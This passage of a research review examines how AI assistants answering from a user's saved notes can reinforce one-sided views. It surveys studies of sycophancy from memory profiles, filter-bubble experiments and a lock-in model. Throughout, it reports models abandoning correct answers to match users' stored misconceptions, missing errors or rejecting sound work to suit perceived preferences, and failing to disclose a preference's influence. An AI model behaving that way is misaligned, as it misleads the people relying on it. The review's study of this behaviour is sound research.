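This is still an inference, because none of the experiments above compared the same model before and after training for faithfulness. The closest evidence comes from changes to the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a contradicting passage made models rely on the passage more. As a result, they did better on tasks where the passage was supposed to decide the answer and worse on tasks where their own knowledge was. Training could have a similar effect, but it might also teach a model to tell the two kinds of task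 apart.

The standard score gives developers no reason to teach that distinction. If an answer contains $n$ supported statements, adding one accurate statement from outside the documents changes the score from 1 to

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Adding one unsupported statement to an answer with four supported ones lowers its Ragas faithfulness score from 1 to 0.8. The drop is the same whether the added statement accurately describes research the teacher hasn't saved or describes an invented study, because her documents support neither.

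Measuring coverage as well as faithfulness would solve part of the problem. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts in the documents that appear in the answer, and Lai and colleagues use a version of it in their benchmark. The teacher's first answer, which reported three findings and left out two, would score 1 for faithfulness but only 3/5 for coverage. A developer who rewarded both would discourage the model from leaving out opposing findings that the search returned. But if the search returned only findings that supported her view, an answer could score perfectly on both measures and still mislead her.

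Strict faithfulness can also reduce bias when the model has a lean. If training had biased a model toward the view that homework is valuable, restricting it to the teacher's articles would stop it from adding that view to its answers. The answers she got would then depend less on the training data the developers used and more on what she had chosen to save.

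## How much does the model's training change the result?

Training strongly affects how readily a model defers to its user's opinion, but it seems to have less effect on how closely the model follows a one-sided set of documents. An assistant that answers from saved notes can show both behaviors.

### Following documents and deferring to a person

A teacher's AI assistant could tell her, in exactly the same words, that homework does little for young children either because it is following the articles she saved or because it has inferred from her notes that she dislikes homework and is giving the answer she would like.

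To reduce sycophantic deference, developers reward a model for keeping a correct answer when a user states a wrong belief or pushes back. A model that had learned this perfectly could still accept the user's saved notes without questioning them.

A better test would separate the two causes by changing only who is said to hold an opinion. Giving the assistant someone else's library wouldn't separate them, since that changes both the evidence and what the model can infer about its user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind using 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak. The researchers measured a model's support for a position labelled "my" opinion and for the same position labelled "their" opinion. A model that judged only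 the content would support both equally.

The same trick would work on a library. Let $L$ be the stance score of the assistant's answers, and suppose the researchers tell the model either that the notes belong to the person asking or that they belong to a stranger. Compared with a balanced library, the lean then splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{hers}}-L_{\text{balanced}}=(L_{\text{hers}}-L_{\text{stranger's}})+(L_{\text{stranger's}}-L_{\text{balanced}})$$

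The left-hand bracket measures deference, because only the owner has changed, and the right-hand bracket measures the influence of the documents themselves. Nobody seems to have run this test on a library, so the evidence for each part must come from separate experiments.

Whether an assistant defers to the owner of saved notes depends on its training, since some models barely defer at all. So far, though, models have leaned toward the documents themselves whatever their training. All five models that Yang and colleagues tested leaned the way their sources did, even with no user in the prompt to please, although one moved only about half as far as most of the others.

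### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested deference with real users. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

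Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a short text that a model wrote based on those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
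| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With the profiles added, Gemini sided with the user in roughly three-quarters of its answers, up from under a third, while GPT 5.1 showed no clear change. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student.

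Some of the increase can't come from models deferring to an opinion they inferred. Sycophantic answers still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini when the researchers used random conversations that contained nothing about the student. A long prompt can apparently make some models more agreeable whatever it contains.

A second test measured whether models mirror a user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving the models the conversations made no significant difference on its own. Ratings rose only where the model could infer the student's politics. On a four-point scale, they were a quarter to half a point higher when the student called the model's guess very accurate than when the model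 made no guess. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so part of this difference could come from some students giving higher ratings in general.

A user's saved notes may make their opinions easier to infer. Two weeks of questions about coursework and recipes reveal little about someone's politics, but a teacher's 15 clippings about homework and a note calling it "mostly busywork" leave little doubt about what the teacher thinks of it.

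### The claim survives and the correction doesn't

Memory profiles condense what a user said, which can itself cause harm. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST from 598 questions about science, medicine and moral dilemmas. For each question, one model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played an assistant who kindly corrected it. In one conversation, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine.

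A model then answered the original question without context, with the whole conversation, or with memories extracted from it by one of three commercial systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The sycophancy rate is

$$P(y=y^{*}\mid y^{0}=\hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the correct answer, $y^{0}$ is the model's answer without context, $y^{*}$ is the wrong answer that the misconception leads to, and $y$ is the model's new answer. In words, it is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's mistake.

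Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.6% of the moral questions when it had the whole conversation, compared with 40.2% when it had memories from Mem0, 22.3% with MemOS and 15.9% with Zep. All five models in the study became more sycophantic on moral questions with every memory system. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3.0% to at most 6.8%.

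The conversation contains both the mistake and its correction, but the memory systems draw mainly on what the user said. Further tests with GPT-5.2 support this explanation. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the conversation had supported the user's view (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, the challenge lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the admission was saved too. Summaries of similar length that kept both speakers' positions did far less damage, so shortening the conversation wasn't the main problem.

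How the prompt presents the text also matters. When Bensal and colleagues put the full conversation, including corrections, into the format they used for memories, GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions was 21.4%. When they presented the same conversation as ordinary chat, the rate was about 6%.

Highlighting is a kind of extraction by hand. Suppose an article reports that homework made no difference at one school, then adds in the next paragraph that the school set only ten minutes of it a week. If a teacher highlights only the finding, her assistant may retrieve it without the qualification. A highlight keeps the author's words, and the software may be able to return to the full article. But an assistant that searches only the highlights loses the qualification, as Mem0 lost the correction. This is an analogy, because the experiment used users' misconceptions, not published findings.

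Stored text can also improve answers. In another version of the test, the simulated user was right and the assistant agreed. Given this accurate context, GPT-5.2 corrected its answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions it had got wrong, and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. The moral figure is based on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 got about 95% of the 200 right without the context. Still, the results suggest that the model follows stored views whether they are right or wrong, so training it to ignore a user's notes would remove the benefits as well as the harm.

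### Some models barely move

A study from Meta shows how far models differ in their response to a user's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,298 messages written for invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model failed to challenge a claim that needed it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, while a profile of somebody else made almost no difference.

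Every model moved in the same direction, but Claude 4.6 Opus rose by only 0.3 points and GPT-4o Mini by 21.4. The wrong profile had almost no effect, which seems to be good, though not quite conclusive, evidence that the models defer to a particular person. The researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so the matching profile was also more relevant to the subject.

The profile had less effect when it was farther from the message. It added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematics, science and coding separated the two. A personal note that the search places right beside the question might therefore have more influence than the same note deep inside a whole library.

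*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers gave 18 models sets of memories about a user, then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59%, and three models failed every test. But the researchers had used a search procedure to find memories and questions that caused failures, and they counted a test as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The results show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

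Larger models did no better on these tests than smaller ones from the same family, and models that reason before answering did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Resisting memories may also make a model worse at using them when they are relevant. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of relevant memories in 23% of the tests that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of those tests, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy tests. Across all 18 models the two kinds of failure were only weakly related, so a model could in principle do well on both.

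*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports similar evidence. In tests with its PRISK framework, profiles and retrieved memories worsened 13 models' results on sycophantic bias by 61.7% on average. Results on "preference narrowing", where a model reinforces an informational echo chamber, worsened by 41.7%. Preference narrowing is closer to the teacher's problem, because an assistant can leave out one side of a debate without telling her she is right.

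A newer model can defer much less to a user's saved claims. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made doubtful claims in one chat and asked related questions in another. The agent could carry a claim into the second chat only by writing it in its notes. For example, one user insisted that throwing things away is never the answer to clutter, and the agent later advised a client to catalogue every item. With the same agent software, GPT-5.5 relied on such claims in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15.2%.

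Newer models failed less often than older ones, but they still failed more when the claim had been saved in a note. The latest models from four families failed in 40.8% of runs when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8% when it hadn't, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. The gap shrank only from 28.6 points to 24.0, so the changes between generations reduced deference in general more than they reduced the extra effect of a note. The agents chose what to save, so the runs with and without notes may differ in other ways, though comparisons between runs of the same task showed a similar gap.

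Assistants differ in their agent frameworks as well as their training. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs with one framework and in 20.7% with another.

### Notes that make a model too harsh

In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told five Claude models about a painful event and asked for kindness, or described a setback that careless feedback had caused. The models wrote notes about these conversations. They then judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems in new sessions with the notes loaded and a prompt that presented the work as the user's own.

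When the notes included requests for kindness, four of the five models missed significantly more mathematical errors. Sonnet 4.6 overlooked 29.3% of incorrect solutions, up from 22.0%. When the notes included complaints about careless feedback, the models began to reject good work. They claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments without notes, but with these notes the figure rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8.

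These models adapted to what they thought the user wanted, including when that was criticism. Training that simply rewarded disagreement could worsen their tendency to criticize when they think the user wants it.

Liang and colleagues separate two ways this can happen. A model can write a note that is broader than what the user said, such as by turning a request for kindness after a failed exam into a general rule about feedback. It can also apply an accurate note too broadly. The teacher writes her own notes, so the first mistake shouldn't arise unless a model rewrites them, as in an LLM wiki. The second could easily arise if, for example, she wrote "homework is mostly busywork" about the reading logs at her school and her assistant used it in an answer about homework in general.

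### A preference filed in a workspace

Of these experiments, the closest to a working library comes from finance. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about company accounts and added information about the user that pointed to a wrong answer. They put this information either in the prompt or in the result of a memory tool, which the model consults much as an assistant consults saved notes.

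One example concerns how long Amazon took to pay its suppliers in 2017. The added text describes a comparison sheet in the user's workspace. The sheet calculates the figure from the amount owed at the end of the year instead of the average over the year, and doesn't adjust for changes in inventory. A model that uses this method doesn't get the expected number.

GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of questions shows why resistance to an argument isn't enough:

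| What the user contributed | Accuracy of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| A reply rejecting its answer | 91% |
| A reply proposing a wrong answer | 87% |
| A contrary preference from the memory tool | 79% |
| A contrary preference in the prompt | 49% |

The model resisted open disagreement but deferred to a written preference. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell further, from 83% to 39% with the memory tool and to 24% with the prompt. Neutral details about the user had little effect on either model, so personal information alone didn't cause the drop. Training that covers only arguments in conversation may not fix this weakness.

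Some of these errors are debatable. If the user's team does calculate payment times that way, the user may want the model to follow that method, provided it mentions doing so, which it often didn't. In a second set of tasks, where models had to find the financial documents themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 never acknowledged the influence of a preference that came from the memory tool, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 54%.

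### From stored opinions to saved articles

Nearly all of this evidence concerns statements by or about the user. A library is mostly other people's writing, and models seem to treat that quite differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always repeated the false answers in Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence documents. But when Bensal and colleagues gave it memories of a user's scientific misconception, it replaced at most 6.8% of its correct answers with the user's mistake. The two tests used different questions, and Sonnet often couldn't have answered the document questions correctly on its own, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The gap is still so wide that the source of a claim probably matters. Sonnet appears to treat a document as information and a user's belief as possibly wrong, at least on scientific questions.

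If so, training against sycophancy mainly keeps the model from agreeing too readily with the notes the teacher wrote herself. It helps less with the articles she selected, because the model receives them as documents, without the signs of a user's opinion that the training teaches it to resist.

An assistant's notes can also record a user's opinion without marking it as an opinion. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the agent's notes gave a claim more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs, and left out its source in 25.0%. A page in an LLM wiki could record the teacher's remark about busywork in the same way. The remark would then look like background knowledge, and a model trained to question her opinions would have no reason to question it.

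The sizes of the effects don't carry over to saved notes. A rise of 45 points after a model reads a profile of its user is little help in predicting what it would do with 15 articles about homework. The finding that mirroring depends on the model inferring the user's views probably does carry over, since a one-sided library is a clue to its owner's views. That clue can mislead if the owner collected the articles for a debate and doesn't agree with them.

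### What training could still add

Developers can change how much a model defers to users by changing what they reward in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a grading guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each guide and again with a guide that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of guide and 36.9% with the opposite kind. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

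Human ratings, which people often blame for sycophancy, looked like a weaker cause. In three collections of ratings, the answers people preferred were only slightly more validating than the alternatives, and often when agreement was appropriate.

Training directly on misleading preferences has had little success so far. Zhao and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS 20B on 1,000 finance questions, adding contrary preferences to half the data. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 38% with a misleading preference in the prompt, but fell from 32% to 31% with the memory tool. They tested only one small model with one short round of training, so a larger effort might do better. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest penalising inappropriate influence from memories during training, which would also address deference.

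To be less swayed by one-sided documents, a model would have to learn that a user's library is a selected sample. A developer could simulate thousands of research literatures, build a simulated user's library from each one using different saving habits, and reward the model for giving probabilities that match the truth. No one appears to have tried this. If half the simulated users saved evenly and half favoured one side two to one, an ideal model would treat the teacher's library as evidence of about 3.2 to 1, the same weight she should give it if she were unsure of her own saving habits.

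That answer would depend on which users the developer chose. The ideal odds would be about 13 to 1 if nine in ten users saved evenly, but about 1.4 to 1 if only one in ten did. This kind of training replaces the assumption that nobody selected the evidence with a guess about users' saving habits, which nobody has measured.

The training could also make a model too suspicious. A few notes about careless feedback made several Claude models reject around half of the sound arguments they saw, and a model trained to suspect every library might find bias in a balanced one. Developers would also need to test the model on balanced libraries and count how often it wrongly warned users of bias.

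## Does the agreement grow with use, as filter-bubble research might suggest?

Agreement can grow with use, mainly through what the user adds to the library. If the teacher is more likely to save the assistant's answers when they agree with her, her library becomes more one-sided over time. Research on filter bubbles, the closest comparison, has mostly found that people's own choices narrow what they see more than algorithms do. It has also mostly found that changing people's feeds usually has little effect on their opinions, with some recent exceptions.

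### The filter-bubble claim

A filter bubble is the narrowing of what a person sees when a system personalises content to their past behaviour. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term and made it famous with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. According to *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), Pariser worried that search engines, recommendation systems and social networks could reduce people's exposure to diverse viewpoints.

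The filter-bubble idea suggests a loop in which a person clicks on something agreeable, the system offers more of it, and the person clicks again. This loop is hard to test because someone who watches a lot of extreme videos may have found them through recommendations or by searching for them.

In an early attempt to separate the effects of users' choices and Facebook's ranking, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used data on 10.1 million American Facebook users. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* measured how politically similar users' friends were, and then how far the ranking changed the mix of views that reached users. According to Quartz, users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm in determining whether they encountered opposing views. Quartz also points out that the researchers worked at Facebook.

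A 2023 study of Google Search reached a similar conclusion. It covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, whose researchers took part. People's politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with the number of partisan and unreliable news sources Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with the results they chose to follow.

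Neither comparison shows what the same person would have seen by following the algorithm alone. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with bots that copied real people's viewing. The study used 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, 32 mostly centrist and 93 with far-right viewing. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube would treat them as the same kind of user. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

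On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, so the recommendations, if anything, moderated viewing. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. The result applies only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. They gave bots a far-right history and then switched them to a centrist person's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the new videos, though a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

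Saved notes don't lose influence with age in this way, unless the software favours recent ones. An article the teacher saved ten years ago can rank as high as one she saved yesterday. If she changed her mind about homework and began saving findings two to one against her old view, she would have to save another 15 (10 against and 5 for) before the library held 15 on each side.

### Experiments that changed what people saw

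If agreeable content were entrenching people's views, showing them less of it might moderate those views. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this on 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran the experiment with researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner. For three months, Facebook gave a lower rank to everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics.

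Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from the opposing side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources with no clear leaning accounted for the rest of the difference. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users also engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they partly compensated for seeing fewer of them.

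The experiment changed people's exposure to news and politics less than those percentages suggest, because news and political posts each made up only about 7% of what a typical American user saw on Facebook, and people also get information elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding content people agree with might affect them more than removing it does.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube. After each video, the site recommended four more. A balanced version offered two from each side, while a slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

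The slanted list changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. But their opinions barely changed. The only significant changes came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than videos of constant extremity.

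A list with three items on one side and one on the other is a little more lopsided than the teacher's library, so this result is fairly reassuring about a single session. It can't show what happens over months, because sessions lasted 23 minutes on average and the recommendations didn't adapt to each person's history.

### Where opinions did change

The most informative exception is an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before it started.

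People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

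Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so much of its influence remained. This could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

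The explanation isn't certain. The researchers randomly assigned the feed people used during the experiment, but people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who chose different feeds may have differed in other ways. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as Republicans, so this isn't a filter bubble in Pariser's sense. The change in opinion, though, appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

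Still, the proposed mechanism closely resembles saving to a library. On X, accounts that the algorithm suggested became part of the user's own list. Similarly, if the teacher saves an article her assistant found on the web, or an answer it wrote, it becomes part of her collection. It could then keep affecting the answers she gets after she moves to a better assistant.

Other experiments have changed feeds in more targeted ways. One used a browser extension to re-rank posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Moving these posts up increased people's dislike of the other party and moving them down reduced it, according to the summary in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment with 9,386 social media users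 and five alternative ranking algorithms, four meant to reduce polarization and one to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers report that it is possible to reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement.

These results are good evidence that feeds can change people's minds, but they depend on which posts an algorithm promotes. They don't show that repeated exposure to agreeable material steadily hardens people's views.

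### From a feed to a library

The finding that people's own choices matter more than algorithms is less comforting for someone who uses saved notes. People on Facebook or YouTube choose from material they only partly control, while nearly everything in a library of saved notes is there because the user chose it. If choice has more influence than algorithms in feeds, it should have even more in such a library.

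Feeds also show people material they didn't ask for. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Facebook's own account of the 2015 research (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), cites an earlier finding that much of what people see and share comes from friends they interact with less often. If a former classmate posts an article in favour of homework, it can appear in the teacher's feed without her choosing it, but it enters her library only if she saves it.

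The weak effects on opinion may not apply to these assistants either. Politics was a small part of what Facebook users saw during the 2020 experiment, whereas an answer about homework consists almost entirely of material on homework, and the teacher sees it when she wants to know about the subject. She has already read most of that material, though, so it may have little further effect on her opinion.

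The lean in the assistant's answers can also grow even if the teacher's views don't change. This would still be a problem, because she might use the answers to write a school policy or to brief colleagues who have never seen her library.

Finally, a feed shows its items separately. Someone scrolling past three posts against homework and one in favour can see that the mix is uneven. An assistant combines the passages it retrieves into a few paragraphs. The teacher would have to open the citations to see the mix, and even then she would see only the passages the assistant cited.

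### How an agreeable answer affects the next question

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people search differently when an assistant writes the answer. They asked 115 Americans to research one of three subjects, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Participants used a conventional search engine, a chatbot without references or a chatbot with references. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each subject, and the chatbots used RAG with a 2023 version of GPT-4.

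The researchers classified every query by whether it favoured the participant's existing view. Their score is the percentage of queries that favoured that view minus the percentage that went against it. The score averaged 1.5% with conventional search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave references. People wrote longer and more expressive questions to the chatbots, which may have let them include more of their opinions.

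Afterwards, participants read two new articles, one on each side. Chatbot users rated their agreement with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points higher on a five-point scale than their agreement with the opposing one. Among people who had used conventional search, the gap was 0.8 points. But chatbot and search users did not differ detectably in how far their stated opinions had moved or in how one-sided their essays were. The balanced collection may have offset the chatbot users' slanted questions.

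The follow-up study is closer to the case of an assistant that answers from saved notes. Sharma and colleagues recruited another 148 people and gave them chatbots that leaned towards or against their views. The agreeable chatbot searched only documents that were neutral or supported the participant's side, and the researchers also instructed it to favour that side.

| | Agreeable chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
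|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of queries towards own view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Slant of essays towards own view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift in opinion towards own side, in points | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People's questions leaned towards their own views almost three times as much with the agreeable chatbot as with the neutral one. For essays and opinions, neither difference between the two chatbots quite reached statistical significance. An opposing chatbot did almost nothing to balance people's questions.

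People also had trouble noticing the slant when it favoured them. They rated the agreeable chatbot only slightly more biased towards their views than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. They clearly noticed when a chatbot opposed them. References were little help, since participants in the two studies clicked fewer than one per session on average.

These were small studies with short sessions, averaging three or four queries. The follow-up reused the neutral group from the first study, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the neutral chatbot and the other two. They also changed the documents and the instructions together, so it's impossible to tell how much effect a one-sided collection would have by itself.

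If the result carries over, agreement could grow within a conversation even though the teacher saves no new notes. An answer against homework would lead her to ask a more slanted question, the search would favour passages that match it, and the next answer would lean further against homework. This effect is limited because, at worst, the search would return only the supporting findings among her 15. It might also fade when she starts a new conversation, though in Batista and Griffiths' experiment three exchanges were enough to raise people's confidence.

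### Saving the answers

Growth from month to month requires new material. The simplest source is the assistant itself, if the user saves its answers.

Suppose the teacher starts with 10 notes for her view and 5 against. She asks a variety of questions about homework and saves five answers a month. The stance of the answers follows the library, so at first there are two supporting answers for each opposing one. She keeps supporting answers at twice the rate of opposing ones, the same habit she has with articles. If the library holds $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing notes, the five answers she saves contain on average

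$$5\times\frac{2S}{2S+O}\ \text{supporting}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\times\frac{O}{2S+O}\ \text{opposing}$$

In the first month, she saves four supporting answers and one opposing answer, which brings the library to 14 supporting and 6 opposing. The table compares this with saving five answers regardless of their stance.

| Time | Saves supporting answers at twice the rate | Ratio | Saves answers regardless of stance | Ratio |
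|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 for, 5 against | 2.0 | 10 for, 5 against | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 14 for, 6 against | 2.3 | 13.3 for, 6.7 against | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 18.1 for, 6.9 against | 2.6 | 16.7 for, 8.3 against | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 22.3 for, 7.7 against | 2.9 | 20 for, 10 against | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 62 for, 13 against | 4.8 | 50 for, 25 against | 2.0 |

Faithful answers alone therefore preserve the two-to-one ratio. It grows only because the teacher applies her preference again to material that already reflects it.

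But the problem can still get worse while the ratio stays stable. If a reader counted each saved answer as a separate finding, the face-value odds would rise from 32 to 1 at the start to 1,024 to 1 after three months of saving answers regardless of stance, or to over 25,000 to 1 with selective saving. Both figures would still be based on only the original 15 findings.

The AI answers also begin to displace the teacher's original findings in search results. After a year, 60 of the 75 notes are AI answers, so a search that picked five notes at random would return one original finding on average. A real search might return fewer, because a saved answer probably resembles her next question more closely than a journal article does.

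The growth depends on several assumptions, including that answers reflect the library in proportion. If each answer instead matched the majority view among its five passages, about 83% of answers would support the teacher's view in the first month, because a random five from her library contains an opposing majority only 17% of the time. Saving five of these answers regardless of stance would raise the ratio to 2.4. An assistant can therefore amplify the lean just by turning mixed notes into a firm verdict, even if the notes support every sentence it writes.

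Slanted questions can have a similar effect. Suppose the wording of the teacher's questions makes the search favour supporting notes by 1.2 to 1, about the largest gap that Tang and colleagues found with real questions. If the answers follow the notes retrieved, the ratio would reach about 2.6 after a year, even though she again shows no preference in what she saves.

Saving new articles slows the growth. If the teacher also saves five articles a month from evenly split research, with her usual two-to-one preference, the ratio levels off at about 3.3 to one. Her preference has filtered these articles only once, so they keep the library closer to two to one. The lean grows most when a library's owner has stopped reading new articles and only asks questions.

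A preference for surprising answers would reverse the process. If she saved opposing answers at twice the rate of supporting ones, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 after one month. Researchers don't seem to have measured which AI answers people save, so even the direction of the effect in real libraries is uncertain.

### How recommender systems feed on themselves

Recommender systems have a comparable training loop. Developers train them on users' clicks, but users could click only on what earlier versions recommended. Liu and colleagues cite Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), who found that this loop can make users' behaviour more alike.

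*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* studies a related loop, in which clicks raise an item's rank and a higher rank brings more clicks. In a controlled experiment, combining personalization with a reward for engagement polarized the audience and increased its consumption of ideologically extreme items. In a library, the teacher's decision to save something plays the role of the click. A basic search ranks by similarity and doesn't use her clicks, so one-sided clicking wouldn't change the ranking unless the product added such a feature.

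Researchers disagree about how often feedback loops in recommender systems produce echo chambers in practice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) list experiments and simulations that found echo chambers, along with studies that didn't, and say that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues consider a larger loop, in which language models learn beliefs from people and then pass them back. They call it "lock-in" when a belief becomes dominant and so persistent that contrary evidence hardly affects it.

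Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it with some random error and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat that report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

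The outcome depends on trust. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group locks in to a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly beliefs return after passing from people to the AI and back. If it is above 1, each round trip amplifies old beliefs, and new measurements soon have almost no influence. If it is 1 or below, everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth.

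With 100 people, trust levels only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. A teacher alone with her assistant is much further from the threshold, because $N$ is 2 and the product of the two trust levels must exceed 1. She or the assistant would have to trust the other's belief more than their own. If each trusted the other's belief as much as their own, they would be exactly at the threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations at that point, beliefs still tended towards the truth but became overconfident. Something similar happens when the teacher saves answers regardless of their stance, since the ratio stays the same while the apparent evidence grows.

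In one respect, the teacher is worse off than the people in the model. They keep making new measurements that are right on average, and these eventually correct a weak loop. Her new articles wouldn't correct the lean caused by her saving habit, because she chooses them by the same habit.

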